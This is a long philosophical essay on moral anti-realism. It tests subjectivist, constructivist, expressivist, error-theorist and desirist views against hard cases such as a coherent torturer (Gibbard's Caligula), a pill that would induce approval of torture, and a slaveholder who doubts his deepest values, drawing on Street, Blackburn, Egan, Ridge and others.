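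In *Reasons and Moral Anti-Realism*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagines people with a strong desire to throw a mug across the room, to smash a hand against a table, or to take a drug that would give them no pleasure. He thinks none of them has any reason to act on the desire, and subjectivists who follow Hubin can agree if these are mere urges. He anticipates something like this reply by distinguishing inclinations from aims. Inclinations, he says, come over people involuntarily and can't be called rational or irrational. Aims are what people are ultimately trying to bring about, and he thinks they can be mistaken. So the cases that test antirealism are those in which someone adopts something pointless as an aim.

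Suppose a man wants to eat a car. An antirealist will first point out that he presumably also wants to avoid internal bleeding, see his children, and be able to eat dinner next week. The wish to eat the car conflicts with all of these, and he can condemn it himself once he thinks about them. Even if he doesn't care about his future, eating the car will start to hurt him this afternoon, and few people are indifferent to that.

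Bentham's Bulldog gives a harder case, in which the pain is happening now, so the dispute between Sobel and Shemmer about future concerns does not apply. He imagines being indifferent, at a high level, to pain that comes from his colon, though he cannot tell it from pancreatic pain by how it feels. Writhing and screaming, he tells the doctor to find the source, treat the pain if it comes from the pancreas, and leave it alone if it comes from the colon. He finds colon pain unpleasant but has no real desire to avoid it.

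If Sobel is right that disliking a sensation is a well-informed attitude that gives us reasons, an antirealist can say that the patient has a strong reason to accept treatment whatever the doctor finds. A subjectivist who thinks that reflective views automatically outrank feelings would have to leave him in pain, but the case of Huck suggested that reflective views don't have this priority. Nothing else in the patient's outlook seems to support his policy. He has no theory about colons, gains nothing by his indifference, and doesn't know whether he is supposed to mind the pain until the doctor reports back. Since he dislikes the pain so much that he is screaming, he could fairly conclude by his own standards that he should give up the policy. If he were lying there calmly, he would be like Indy, and the claim that he is obviously irrational would be much weaker.

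The antirealist seems to have the stronger argument about the triangular sandwiches. Bentham's Bulldog says that antirealists cannot explain how his brother went wrong if wanting triangular sandwiches was as legitimate an aim as avoiding agony. They can reply that the boy did not go wrong, and that he presumably enjoyed his lunch more when he got triangles. He would have made a mistake if he had believed that triangular sandwiches were more nourishing, or that it mattered how other families cut theirs.

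The remaining case is a man who wants to eat a car, has no other desire that eating it would frustrate, and would feel the same however long he thought about it. Lance Bush, who defends moral antirealism, says that we can call this desire alien or harmful but that the man is not mistaken, a view Bentham's Bulldog finds incredible.

He also argues that "you have a reason to do it" can't just mean "it serves your desires". If it did, telling a friend who murders for fun that he has a reason to stop would be a misuse of words or trivially false, but it is plainly neither. This is a good argument against treating subjectivism as a definition, but most of the antirealists discussed here don't treat it as one. Gibbard's expressivist can sincerely tell the friend that he has a reason to stop. Sobel explicitly treats subjectivism as a substantive account of our reasons.

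Chappell makes a point like the blogger's earlier one about the ticket to Paris. He says that a theory on which reasons only pass from ends to means is like an irrigation system with no liquid in it. Antirealists will reply that caring about something supplies the liquid. A commenter under the blogger's post goes further and reports having no intuition that there are reasons of the kind the blogger describes. For this commenter, a reason is whatever weighs in a person's decision, and someone who stayed up too late may regret it the next day without having violated anything.

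At this point neither side can say much to persuade the other. Realists start from the conviction that the man who wants to eat a car is getting something wrong, and they count it against any theory that denies this. Bush does not share the conviction, so he does not think his theory leaves anything out. The two sides can agree about everything else, including how much eating the car will hurt and whether to hide it from the man. The conviction is hard to test, because few readers manage to imagine the man as the story requires. A person with no desire that conflicted with eating the car would not flinch when the metal cut his mouth, but most people imagine him flinching.

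## A torturer whose values are consistent

The man who wants to eat a car mainly harms himself, and his critics call him little worse than "irrational". People call someone who wants others to suffer "cruel" or "evil", and his victims will hardly care whether he reasons correctly. So an antirealist who can find no mistake in the torturer's reasoning may still be able to condemn him.

Korsgaard argued that anyone who values anything must value humanity in everybody. Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, gave the counterexample that philosophers now use as a test case. He imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, whose only policy in life is to make others suffer as much as possible. Caligula understands his victims' pain, since he needs an accurate idea of it to increase it, and picturing it more vividly would only please him. His aims never conflict,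 and he has no buried pity that anyone could appeal to.

If Korsgaard is right, a torturer's values could not be consistent, because his own valuing would commit him to caring about the people he tortures. But it is hard to see why it would. Caligula can think his aims matter because they are his, without seeing that as a reason to think other people's aims matter.

### Reasons to torture and reasons to stop it

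Street accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture. Her constructivism derives a person's reasons from their own values, and nothing in his values counts against torture. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a familiar complaint that constructivists give some people too many reasons, as in this case, and others too few. For example, someone who sees no reason to save a drowning child, even if he would lose nothing by it, may turn out to have none.

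Street can still criticise most real sadists. When a person's judgements conflict, Street gives priority to the one that more of their other judgements support, much as Huck's sympathy took priority over his principle when judged against his whole outlook. In her example, a woman thinks she should eat a bowl of chili that contains nuts, to which she is allergic, but also thinks she should live a long and healthy life. Her concern for her health wins because so much else in her outlook depends on it. By the same test, a man with a sadistic streak who also loves his family and wants friends is at fault. But the ideally coherent Caligula is not, because his judgements don't conflict in this way.

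Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, agrees with Street about Caligula and argues that the conclusion is easier to accept than it looks. If Caligula has reason to torture, it doesn't follow that anyone else has reason to let him. On a constructivist view, whether I should stop him depends on my values, because the action would be mine. If I care about his victims, I have reason to lock him up, and I don't first have to prove that he has made a mistake. Barros borrows P. F. Strawson's distinction between treating people as partners in argument and treating them as objects to manage. We can fight Caligula, or even negotiate with him, but we can't reason with him about whether suffering is bad.

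Barros adds that the further away someone's conduct is, the less it interferes with what we value. He thinks this helps to explain why, in experiments, people were readier to accept that neither side of a moral disagreement was mistaken when the two sides came from very different cultures. The explanation suits cultural disagreements better than it suits Caligula. If he ruled a planet that nobody could reach, we could not act against him, but most people would think no better of what he did there. An antirealist can agree with them, because one can care about people in pain without being able to help them. Barros grants that nobody has run the experiment with Caligula, and that many participants thought one side must be wrong even when the cultures were very different.

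Gibbard's verdict is harsher than Street's. In his Tanner Lectures, Gibbard (2007) treats thoughts about what someone ought to do as plans. I can plan for tomorrow, and also for situations I will never face, such as being Brutus on the Ides of March and deciding what to do about Caesar. Thinking that Brutus ought not to have joined the conspiracy means planning not to join it in the case where I am Brutus.

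Suppose I plan what to do if I were Caligula, with his power, his victims and his desires. I plan not to torture anyone, and "Caligula ought not to torture" expresses that plan. His desires are part of the situation I am planning for, and I still have to decide how much weight to give them. When I plan for being someone who loves olives, I give that desire some weight and plan to eat them, but I give no weight to Caligula's desire to hear screams.

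Gibbard does not think logic forces anyone to count suffering against an action. A set of plans is inconsistent if no complete plan for living could include all of them, as when someone plans to be in California and on top of Mount Kenya on the same day. Caligula's plans pass this test, even though he counts suffering in favour of an action and I count it against. Neither of us can give a further reason for weighing suffering as we do. Gibbard calls such judgements intuitions, and argues that nobody can plan without trusting some of them.

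Appealing to better conditions for judging does not settle the matter either. For Gibbard, calling conditions ideal means planning to trust the judgements people make in them. If Caligula would still endorse torture when calm and fully informed, I can conclude that calm and information are not enough to make his judgements worth trusting.

Street and Gibbard would both want Caligula stopped, but they disagree about whether he has reason to stop. Like Gibbard, realists say he does, but they think Gibbard's explanation of that claim leaves out the main point. On their view, the victims' agony gives Caligula a decisive reason not to cause it, and would do so even if nobody had ever planned anything. A realist need not call him irrational, because his logic may be perfect and his failure more like that of a man who can't see what is in front of him. So realists, too, can call a desire wrong without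 finding a flaw in the person's reasoning.

### The husband who does not care

The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1979 that people have reason to do only what they could come to want by deliberating soundly from the motives they already have. Someone who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix it with tonic, just as the man with the poisonous mushrooms had no reason to eat them.

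In a later essay on blame, Williams considered a man who treats his wife badly. A critic tells him that he has a reason to be nicer to her because she is his wife, and he replies that he does not care. Williams held that the man has no such reason if nothing in his outlook would lead him to care, however well he thought about it. But the critic can still say that he is ungrateful, selfish and brutal. The critic can truthfully call him cruel if he knowingly hurts his wife and does not mind, and unjust if he takes what he would never give, whether or not he objects to being cruel or unjust.

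Blackburn says much the same in an interview with Dall'Agnol (2002), *Quasi-Realism in Moral Philosophy*. Someone who knows all the facts and refuses to draw the moral conclusion may be awful or evil but has made no logical mistake, and "pure logic won't bring you back into the ranks of the good." On his view, the fault is in the person's feelings and practical sense.

A critic can condemn the husband without calling him irrational, because calling him cruel is a judgment about how he treats his wife, not how he thinks. She can make that judgment by her own standards.

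Condemnation may also change him. Williams thought blame can work on people who lack the particular reason, provided they want the respect of the person blaming them. The husband may not care about his wife but may dislike how his friends now look at him, which gives him a reason he didn't have before. But as Barros points out, Caligula doesn't care about anybody's respect. Blaming him could still serve a purpose that the philosopher Elinor Mason has described, which is to show other people, including his victims, where the speaker stands.

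T. M. Scanlon (1998) objected that Williams could not call the husband cruel while denying that he has a reason to behave differently, because to be cruel or inconsiderate is to be unmoved by considerations that are reasons. Williams challenged people who talk like this to say what "he has a reason" adds to "it would be better if he were nicer to her". A realist thinks it adds that the husband himself is missing something. Gibbard would say that it adds a plan for what to do if one were him. An antirealist who follows Williams must treat "he has a reason" as a misleading way of putting pressure on the man.

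Realists object that if Williams is right and Caligula is missing nothing, then he seems to be simply a danger, like a tiger, and people shoot tigers without resenting them. The comparison is unfair to the antirealist in one respect. Unlike a tiger, Caligula knows that he causes pain and that his victims beg him to stop, and he carries on for that reason. People who resent him are responding to these facts. But they can't tell him that he should have known better, if this means that he could have worked out from what he cares about that he should stop. They may feel this as a loss, since victims usually want the person who mistreated them to be wrong by more than the victims' own standards.

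### A pill that would make you approve

You can also apply the case to yourself. Suppose a pill would give you Caligula's desires and make you approve of them. After swallowing it, you would torture people, enjoy it and never regret it.

Simple subjectivism, the view that "torture is wrong" means "I disapprove of torture", has an embarrassing implication. If you took the pill, you would approve of torture, so it would be right rather than wrong. A subjectivist tempted to torture could therefore avoid doing wrong either by refraining or by taking the pill.

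Blackburn avoids this by holding that someone who says "If I approved of kicking dogs, it would still be wrong" is judging the imagined case by the feelings she has now. In the same way, you can say "If I took the pill, torture would still be wrong" and mean that you now oppose the torture you would then commit. You can also oppose your future approval, since it would help to keep the torture going.

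The later self's satisfaction is therefore no reason to take the pill. Recovered anorexia patients could sometimes name a mistake they had made while ill, such as expecting to be worthless without the illness, but the person who has taken the pill has corrected no mistake. Blackburn's account of moral knowledge, from the same 2002 interview, explains the difference. He would claim to know that people should not be unkind to children, because he cannot imagine a good argument that would change his mind, but he only believes that there should be a minimum wage, because an economist might persuade him that it does harm. The pill would overturn your conviction about torture, but you could not regard the change as learning anything.

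A constructivist like Street takes a position between the subjectivist's and Blackburn's. Nothing you value today supports taking the pill, so you have strong reason to refuse it, and if someone is going to force it on you, you have reason to warn your neighbours. But once the pill had worked, your reasons would follow from your new values, and you would have reason to torture. The constructivist can therefore say that you ought to avoid becoming this person, which the subjectivist cannot, but she cannot agree with Blackburn that this person ought to stop.

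Blackburn's conditional does not capture everything people mean when they say that wrongness is independent of us. A cleverer subjectivist could say that "wrong" means "what I disapprove of with the attitudes I actually have". Since your actual attitudes are the ones you have before taking the pill, this subjectivist can also say that torture would still be wrong if you took it. Yet on that theory torture is wrong *because* you disapprove of it, which sounds backwards. *Quasi-Dependence (2020)* argues that the usual quasi-realist account confuses whether wrongness depends on our attitudes with whether it would change if they changed. It proposes treating such "because" claims as expressing an attitude that rests on another state of mind. For example, your disapproval of kicking dogs may rest on your belief that it hurts them, and not on your noticing that you disapprove. Someone who says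 that kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them, and not because she disapproves, is expressing disapproval that rests on that belief.

Even with the repair, people can use the account whatever their values. After taking the pill, you could say, "Torture was fine even when I disapproved of it," and express your new attitude to your old situation just as competently.

### Street's charge against quasi-realists

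Street attacked the quasi-realist position in a 2011 paper subtitled "Why Quasi-Realists Can't Have It Both Ways", and Blackburn replied in *Sharon Street on The Independent Normative Truth as such*. Street starts with two people, one who thinks kicking dogs would be wrong even if everybody approved of it, and one who thinks it would be fine even if everybody objected. Their standards are opposed, but both accept that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Street describes them both as believing in the independent normative truth "as such", and says that quasi-realists believe in it too.

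She then asks how our judgements came to match this truth, given that evolution shaped them. Evolution may have pushed them towards it, away from it, or in directions that have nothing to do with it. We can explain why we are reliable about ordinary objects. Creatures that could not detect logs tripped over them, so the logs are part of the explanation. But creatures that valued survival left more descendants whether or not survival was really valuable, so its being valuable is not part of the explanation of why we value it. If our starting values were badly wrong, making them more coherent would not help. So either quasi-realists mean what they say about independence, and have the same reason as realists to doubt all their moral judgements, or they are not entitled to say it.

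Blackburn replies that Street has quietly changed the kind of independence under discussion. He set out to defend only the everyday kind that his conditional about dogs expresses. He regards a truth that all our feelings might miss, and that only someone with no values could check, as a philosopher's invention that he never promised to defend. He compares her argument to the old sceptical argument that because our eyes sometimes deceive us, they may always do so.

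If asked whether evolution has led us towards moral truth, he would start from judgements he is sure of, such as that happiness is better than misery and that sympathy is good. He would then look at how evolution could have produced creatures who think so, and be glad that it did. If someone told him that Nietzsche thought sympathy was bad, he could worry about it for a while, but he would still rely on his other values as he thought it through.

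He also argues that the same charge applies to Street. She allows that people can be mistaken about what their own values imply, so she too accepts that something might be wrong even though we think it isn't. If she denies that a world where people enjoy cruelty to animals is worse than ours, he thinks her position is far less attractive than his.

The first countercharge is only partly fair. The mistakes Street allows are mistakes by the standard of a person's other values, and the pill would change those too. She doesn't need a truth that stays the same through such a change, so her question about evolution doesn't apply to her own view in the same form. The second countercharge is stronger. By her own values she can call the cruel world horrible, but she has to add that its inhabitants may have reason to keep it that way.

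Blackburn's method of starting from what one is sure of seems sound, and realists use it too. Street has asked them a similar question: why should we not expect to be as blind to the independent truth as Caligula is? They can reply that they need not consider every conceivable set of values equally likely to be correct. But Caligula could also start from what he is sure of, and credit evolution with enabling him to see the point of torture. *Quasi‐realism and Relativism*, a review of one of Blackburn's books, raises this as a worry about his view, since if an ethic reflects people's attitudes, different attitudes would seem to yield different ethics with an equal claim to truth.

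Blackburn can deny that the claims are equal, just as an antirealist could deny that Miss Watson's values and the reader's are equal. A realist will say that this only repeats the condemnation, and she wanted something that makes it correct. Andy Egan has pressed the further problem of whether a quasi-realist can also admit that his own deepest convictions may be wrong.

### Error theorists and moral make-believe

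An error theorist thinks no desire is wrong or permissible, including Caligula's. Taking the pill would not change this, so she avoids the simple subjectivist's conclusion that the pill would make torture right. She can still dread Caligula, help his victims escape, and refuse the pill because she does not want to become like him. She gives up only the claim that a moral truth supports these responses.

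The philosopher Catherine Wilson describes how the world might look to someone who went further and thought that nothing was better or worse than anything else. To this person, disease would be no worse than health. She would still have preferences, admire and deplore things, feel deep dismay at some political events, and understand words like "atrocity". When others rejoiced at the birth of a child, she would suppose only that such events draw happy words and gestures from the people involved. Wilson says she finds this picture hard to keep in mind. Someone watching Caligula torture people would surely find it harder, though the difficulty may show only how strong our feelings are.

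People who criticize their own desires may miss moral words more than people who criticize Caligula. Ruth could tell herself that she would rather not want to humiliate Colin, but "I would rather not" is easier to override than "it's wrong". Richard Joyce's fictionalism, which Schwarz discusses alongside Blackburn's view in *Lewis on Quasi-Realism*, would let her keep the stronger words. On Joyce's proposal, we go on saying that cruelty is wrong, and explain that we are only pretending to assert it when someone presses us in a philosophy seminar. Joyce thinks this pretense can strengthen self-control, since people who treat an option as forbidden spend less time talking themselves into it. But when tempted, Ruth could easily remind herself that the wrongness is only a story, so the fiction probably helps most when she doesn't stop to examine it.

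David Lewis argued in 2005 that quasi-realism is a kind of fictionalism, and Blackburn protested that he does not regard "cruelty is wrong" as a useful pretence. Schwarz thinks Lewis had something else in mind. On his reading, realists also make theoretical claims, for example that we detect properties which inevitably make us favour or oppose whatever has them. A quasi-realist who echoed everything realists say would have to say this too, but he became a quasi-realist because he thought it false, so he could only be pretending. A reader commenting on Schwarz's post replied that Blackburn wants to recover what people say when they make moral judgements, and can reject philosophers' theories about those judgements. That seems right about Blackburn's aim, and it suits the critic of Caligula, who needs "torture is wrong" but does not need a theory of how properties move us. The reply works only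 if Blackburn can stop the ordinary claims from implying the theoretical ones, and Schwarz doubts that the two are easy to separate.

### Whose desires count

In *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts*, the blogger Alonzo Fyfe (2012) offers a way to call a desire bad without relying on values built into the world or on the agreement of the person who has the desire. His theory, desirism, rates a desire by its effect on other desires. He thinks that desires are the only reasons for action, and that praise and condemnation can strengthen or weaken desires by acting on the brain's reward system. If other people's cruelty gets in the way of what I want, I have a reason to discourage it. Nearly everybody has strong reason to encourage certain aversions in everyone else, such as aversions to killing, lying and breaking promises.

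Fyfe says that whether people generally have reason to encourage an aversion is a matter of fact, like the distance between the earth and the sun, and doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. By this standard, Caligula's desire is about as bad as a desire can be, because it aims at frustrating other people's desires. His consistency doesn't make it any better, and Fyfe doesn't need to call him irrational. Ruth can also discover that people have good reason to discourage desires like her wish to humiliate Colin, and this is true even on days when she doesn't care.

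What she should do with the discovery is less clear. Eli Horowitz, commenting on the post, compared morality with basketball. A defender who jumps whenever an opponent pretends to shoot is playing badly, however much he wants to jump. His desires don't explain why it is bad play, and Horowitz thought that facts about which desires people encourage could not explain why cruelty is wrong either. Fyfe replied that jumping too early matters only because somebody wants to win. But Caligula does not want what other people want. Fyfe can tell him that they have reason to condemn him, but Caligula already knows that, and Fyfe can't give him a reason to agree with them. Fyfe left the question of why anyone should be moral for a later post.

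The theory also depends heavily on whose desires it counts. When a reader asked whether ignorant people could be left out, Fyfe answered that it was better to include "everybody - or virtually everybody", partly because people are often wrong about who is ignorant. That seems to include Caligula. One victim's desires could hardly outweigh his by number alone, although many other people would share the victim's desires. It is harder to say whether dogs count, because they have desires but cannot praise or condemn anyone. If only the reasons of those who can praise and condemn matter, kicking a dog is bad only to the extent that people mind it or that it makes people treat one another worse.

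Suppose the pill got into the water supply and turned everybody into a Caligula. Each person would presumably still have reason to discourage others from torturing him, if only because it would keep him from torturing people himself, and reason to encourage them to torture everyone else. Which desires people generally had reason to promote would depend on the balance of all these reasons, and some forms of cruelty might well come out as good. Fyfe could fairly answer that people are not like this, and that cruelty comes out as bad given the desires they actually have. But someone who learned today that the pill was about to enter the water supply could condemn what would follow without first working out that balance. On Blackburn's account, she could do so by the attitudes she has now.

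## Someone who doubts their own deepest values

A person offered the pill could refuse it because of her current values, but nobody can refuse their upbringing. Suppose Edmund grows up in a slaveholding family in Virginia in the 1840s and approves of slavery. Unlike Huck, he feels no sympathy that conflicts with this approval, and he would still approve after any reflection he now respects. One night he thinks, "Perhaps even my most basic values are wrong."

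The addict could judge his craving by his love for his daughter, and Nora could test her predictions about life without anorexia. Edmund has nothing like this to rely on, because his beliefs about property and rank support his approval of slavery, and he wants to doubt those beliefs too.

Some antirealists can answer his doubt quickly, but their answers don't help him. An error theorist agrees that his moral beliefs are untrue, but she says the same of the abolitionist's. A constructivist like Street can tell him that he may have misjudged what his values imply, but on her view nothing outside his own outlook could make that outlook as a whole wrong. Quasi-realists have a harder task, because they promise to make sense of ordinary moral thought, which includes the thought that one's own values might be wrong.

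### Doubt as the fear of changing one's mind

Hume held that a passion, unlike a belief, cannot misrepresent anything. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, describes a related difficulty for expressivists, who think moral judgements are more like wants than beliefs. They have to explain what someone is worrying about when he worries that his moral judgement is mistaken.

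Blackburn's answer, in *Ruling Passions* (1998), starts from traits he admires, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people form bad opinions because they lack these traits, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. So when I worry that one of my views is mistaken, I am worrying that I would give it up if I changed in some way I count as an improvement. If Edmund admires well-informed people and has never read anything by someone who escaped slavery, he can wonder whether his approval of slavery would last if he did.

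Blackburn's account explains what it is to doubt a view. Philosophers often turn it into a test of error, on which a view is mistaken if its holder would lose it through some change they consider an improvement, but Bex-Priestley warns against this reading. A quasi-realist can say that Edmund's approval of slavery is mistaken if and only if slavery is wrong, without giving any further account of error, just as the belief that grass is green is mistaken if and only if grass isn't green.

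An improved Edmund might have new ideas about what counts as an improvement. Bex-Priestley pictures a hall of imaginary observers, with the better informed standing further north and the more sensitive further east. Edmund admires someone to the north-east of him, she admires someone else, and so on. The chain may end with an observer who would change nothing about herself, or it may go on forever or loop back to an earlier observer. If it never ends, Edmund needs to know whether the observers agree about slavery from some point on.

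Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, distinguishes three things it could mean for a view to survive improvement. A change could count as an improvement by the standards a person holds now, by those he holds when he makes the change, or by those he holds after all the changes are over. Suppose that Edmund approves of slavery and now respects only the careful reading of law and scripture. His reading leads him to the memoir of a man who escaped slavery, which convinces him to listen to people who have been slaves, and after listening he stops approving of slavery. His approval is stable by his present standards, because he would not now count the listening as an improvement. It is not stable by his standards at each stage, because he would approve of each change when he makes it. Ridge prefers this second test because if a view does not survive such changes, its owner has a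 rational way of giving it up.

So Edmund may be easier to reach than he thinks. He can worry about kinds of reflection that he does not yet respect, and Blackburn's account explains what that worry is. In the hardest case, though, no series of changes, each of which he would welcome at the time, would ever turn him against slavery. His approval is then stable in the sense that Ridge prefers.

### Egan's argument

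Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argues that this is where Blackburn's account breaks down. The argument, spoken by a quasi-realist, runs roughly like this:

1. There is no kind of moral error that other people can make but that I can know, before looking into it, I am not making.
2. A view is stable if no series of changes that its owner would count as improvements would remove it.
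3. Other people's stable views can be mistaken. Edmund's approval of slavery is an example.
4. By Blackburn's account, a view of mine can be mistaken only if some improving change would remove it.
5. If one of my views is stable, no such change would remove it, so none of my stable views can be mistaken.
6. I therefore know in advance that I am safe from an error that Edmund can make, which contradicts step 1.

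Edmund's view is stable because it would survive every change he would consider an improvement. I can still call it mistaken, because I may consider different changes to be improvements, and his view might not survive those. But if one of my own views is stable, it would survive every change I would consider an improvement, so I can't call it mistaken on the same grounds.

The guarantee does not identify which of my views are stable, so I can still doubt any particular one. It ensures only that I am not cut off from the moral truth in the way Edmund is. But if Edmund is a quasi-realist, he will conclude by the same argument that he is safe and the abolitionist may not be. As Ridge points out, everyone who accepts the theory can claim this guarantee, which makes it doubtful that the position is coherent.

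### Attempts to state the doubt

Blackburn replied in *Truth and a Priori Possibility* (2009) that Egan had conflated two claims. The first is that a view is true if no real improvement would undermine it. The second is that a view is true if nothing its owner could *recognise* as an improvement would undermine it. Blackburn accepts the first and rejects the second. Edmund can therefore think that some real improvement would turn him against slavery, though he would never recognise it as one.

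Ridge agrees that Egan conflates the two claims and that this spoils the argument as Egan wrote it. But Sebastian Köhler objected in 2015 that Blackburn had not said what state of mind a person is in when he thinks "I might be mistaken, and stably so". Expressivists need an answer because they explain what moral sentences mean by the states of mind those sentences express. On the original account, Edmund would have to approve of a course of changes, think that it might end his approval of slavery, and also think that no changes he approves of would end it. Köhler argues that nobody can consistently do all three.

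Blackburn also remarked that a false belief can always be improved by replacing it with the truth. In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor replies that this makes the account circular. It explains Edmund's worry that his approval is mistaken as the worry that the approval would not survive improvement, but improvement includes getting rid of mistaken approvals. Beddor groups proposals by Lam and by Horgan and Timmons with Blackburn's, and they face the same difficulty insofar as they explain doubt in the same way.

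Ridge makes room for this doubt by distinguishing what would happen from what could. I can be confident that my pen would fall if I dropped it, yet not completely rule out that it would float. Edmund may likewise think that no reflection would turn him against slavery without being absolutely certain of it. Perhaps an argument he cannot imagine, or a saint whose word he would trust, could change his mind. He can then say that his view is stable but could be mistaken. He couldn't say this if he were absolutely certain that nothing could change his mind, but Ridge blames that on Edmund's dogmatism, not on expressivism. Ridge thinks nobody should be so certain of any basic moral view, even that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, when intelligent colleagues argue that nothing is good at all.

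Ridge's account doesn't quite capture Edmund's fear that he will reflect as well as he ever could and still be wrong. Gamester (2021) points out in *Fallibility without Facts* that a pen that would fall could also fail to fall, but it could not do both at once. Similarly, Ridge lets Edmund think that his view is stable and, separately, that it could be mistaken because it could turn out not to be stable, but not that it could be both stable and mistaken.

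Bex-Priestley makes a similar objection. Even if an expressivist isn't certain that any of her views are stable, she has to accept that any stable view she holds is true. To deny this, she would have to believe both that the view would survive every change she considers an improvement and that it might not, which is a contradiction.

Beddor avoids the problem by explaining doubt in terms of confidence rather than improvement. Someone who says "it might be raining" expresses at least some confidence that it is raining. Likewise, on Beddor's proposal, Edmund's "I might be mistaken" expresses some confidence, however slight, that slavery is wrong. This also fits ordinary language better. Blackburn's account implies that "It might not be wrong to eat meat" means "I might not disapprove of eating meat if I were an ideal judge", which does not seem to be what it means. Edmund can also now say without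 contradiction, "Even if my approval survived every reflection, it might be mistaken", because he is giving some probability to slavery's being wrong on that supposition.

The proposal needs an expressivist account of moral confidence. Confidence can't be strength of disapproval because, as Michael Smith pointed out, people can be very sure that something is slightly wrong, or only half convinced that it is very wrong. Beddor adopts Andrew Sepielli's solution, on which the severity of the blame a person favours corresponds to how wrong he thinks the act is, and how strongly he favours that blame corresponds to his confidence. Edmund's doubt might then be a faint inclination to blame slaveholders, including himself, severely. But rational degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability, and Beddor acknowledges that it isn't clear whether degrees of approval or disapproval do.

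If Beddor can overcome this, he has the best answer to Egan. Bex-Priestley's conditional follows only if doubting a view is fearing that it won't survive improvement, so a quasi-realist who follows Beddor can reject it. Beddor's proposal also helps explain where Edmund's doubt comes from. Part of Edmund's present outlook, however small, already leans towards condemning him. Otherwise he couldn't have the doubt, but the same is true of ordinary beliefs. Someone who is certain that it isn't raining can't think that it might be.

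### Whether the limit matters

Bex-Priestley concludes that Egan is right and that quasi-realists cannot say everything a realist can, but he doesn't regard this as a loss. In Egan's sense, I am "fundamentally mistaken" if I have a false view that no change I would ever accept as an improvement could correct. This is different from being mistaken about fundamentals. Edmund does not know which of his views are stable, so he can think that any of them may be false, including his approval of slavery. But he cannot think that a view of his is false and that no change he would ever accept as an improvement could correct it. On this account, his thought in the night makes sense unless he adds that he is beyond correction.

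Bex-Priestley treats a person's past and future selves like other people in this respect. So Edmund can fear that in twenty years he will be beyond correction, though he can't think he is beyond correction now.

Bex-Priestley's advice to expressivists is "find stability and you'll find truth". Edmund could follow this advice perfectly, collecting evidence, making his views cohere and becoming more sympathetic in every way he values, and still approve of slavery and conclude that it is right. Bex-Priestley would say that the reader is better placed than Edmund because she has the features that make someone a decent moral inquirer and he lacks them, not simply because she is herself. That is a fair reply to the charge of favouritism, but Edmund will say that his own features are the ones that make someone a decent moral inquirer.

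In *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman (2014) thinks Egan has misunderstood smugness. He sees it as a vice in people arguing about how to live together, and its opposite as a feeble lack of confidence in one's own convictions. He admits to being "pretty smug" about the wrongness of torture, though he knows history is full of people who were just as confident in beliefs he rejects. He asks for reciprocity, so I should not expect you to be more willing to change your mind than I am. Quasi-realists can follow that rule as well as anyone.

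By Lenman's rule, Edmund behaves very badly, because he expects the people he enslaves to accept his view of their place and would never let them question it. He also has no right to assume that their disagreement with him can't be resolved. Lenman urges great caution about assuming this, because no real person is fully informed or fully rational. But the rule is for people who want to live together in a moral community, and Edmund does not think he needs the agreement of the people he owns. He can also doubt his values when he is alone, with nobody present to treat fairly or unfairly.

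If a disagreement really could not be resolved, Lenman would stop calling the other side wrong. He imagines the Others, clever creatures in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs strike us as alien and perhaps horrible, and sees no point in calling them mistaken. Gamester asks what we should say if they arrived on Earth. That question applies even more clearly to Edmund, because he lives with some of the people who disagree with him.

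Gamester's own proposal removes the asymmetry between me and other people by counting more than one starting point. A person can move from their starting point to other outlooks through a series of improvements, each judged by the outlook that it improves. Their starting point *favours* condemning slavery if, from any outlook they could reach this way, they could go on to reach one at which they would condemn slavery and never stop. Egan's problem would come back if only my own starting point counted, so Gamester includes every outlook that successful inquiry would lead me to regard as reasonable. If all of them favour condemning slavery, it is determinately wrong. If reasonable outlooks favour opposite answers, the question has no determinate answer, just as there may be no exact force at which a permissible tap on the shoulder becomes an impermissible punch. *Expressivism and moral vagueness*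 (Gamester 2025) develops the idea into a general account of such borderline cases as questions that resist inquiry.

A reader who finds Edmund less sensitive and less imaginative than herself can exclude his outlook for that reason, so slavery remains determinately wrong. If she could find nothing worse about his outlook, she would have to say that the question has no determinate answer, which few people would accept. If Edmund thinks an abolitionist is as reasonable as he is, and neither could ever persuade the other, he has to stop regarding slavery as determinately permissible, even though his own reflection would never have shaken his approval. He still can't conclude that slavery is wrong, only that the question has no determinate answer.

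Gamester also notes that an expressivist can have the realist's doubt indirectly. Edmund may believe expressivism is true without being sure of it. If realism is true instead, his stable values may not match the moral facts. So he can think his deepest values might be wrong, to the extent that he thinks expressivism might be false.

### Whether the realist does better

A realist can state the doubt directly. If slavery is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, Edmund's approval can be both unshakeable and mistaken. A realist can say this without a theory of doubt or a second person whose idea of improvement differs from Edmund's.

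But the realist has to say how Edmund could find out. Edmund can consult his intuitions, but he formed them as a slaveholder's son. He can follow arguments, but only from premises that seem plausible to him, and he will choose advisers he already respects. Making his views more coherent will make his defence of slavery more consistent. Street asked why evolution should have led us to moral truths that played no part in shaping us, and Edmund can ask why his parents' influence should have led him to such truths.

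Realists sometimes answer that we have a faculty of moral intuition that detects moral facts. Gamester finds such a faculty dubious, and Edmund would presumably be relying on it when slavery strikes him as acceptable. If it works badly in him, he needs some way to discover that without using it. Bex-Priestley thinks expressivists are better off because they cannot coherently believe that they are hopelessly cut off from the truth, and so do not have to rule it out. Realists, however, have to explain how they know that Caligula's moral faculties are faulty and their own are not.

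It is odd to count this as an advantage, though. Someone who stops worrying about an error because his theory gives him no way to describe it is no less likely to make it. People also understand many possibilities they could never check, such as that a tree felled two centuries ago had an even number of leaves. The realist can fairly say that Edmund's mistake is another.

The possibility might even affect what Edmund does. If there is a truth he could miss, then the fact that thoughtful people with other upbringings condemn slavery is some evidence against him, and he might hesitate before buying another person. But he still has to decide which people are thoughtful. And since no reflection he would welcome could change his mind, he will explain their disagreement away whether he is a realist or an expressivist. Many defenders of slavery believed that God had ordained it, and were confident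 that this standard, which did not depend on their own attitudes, supported their view.

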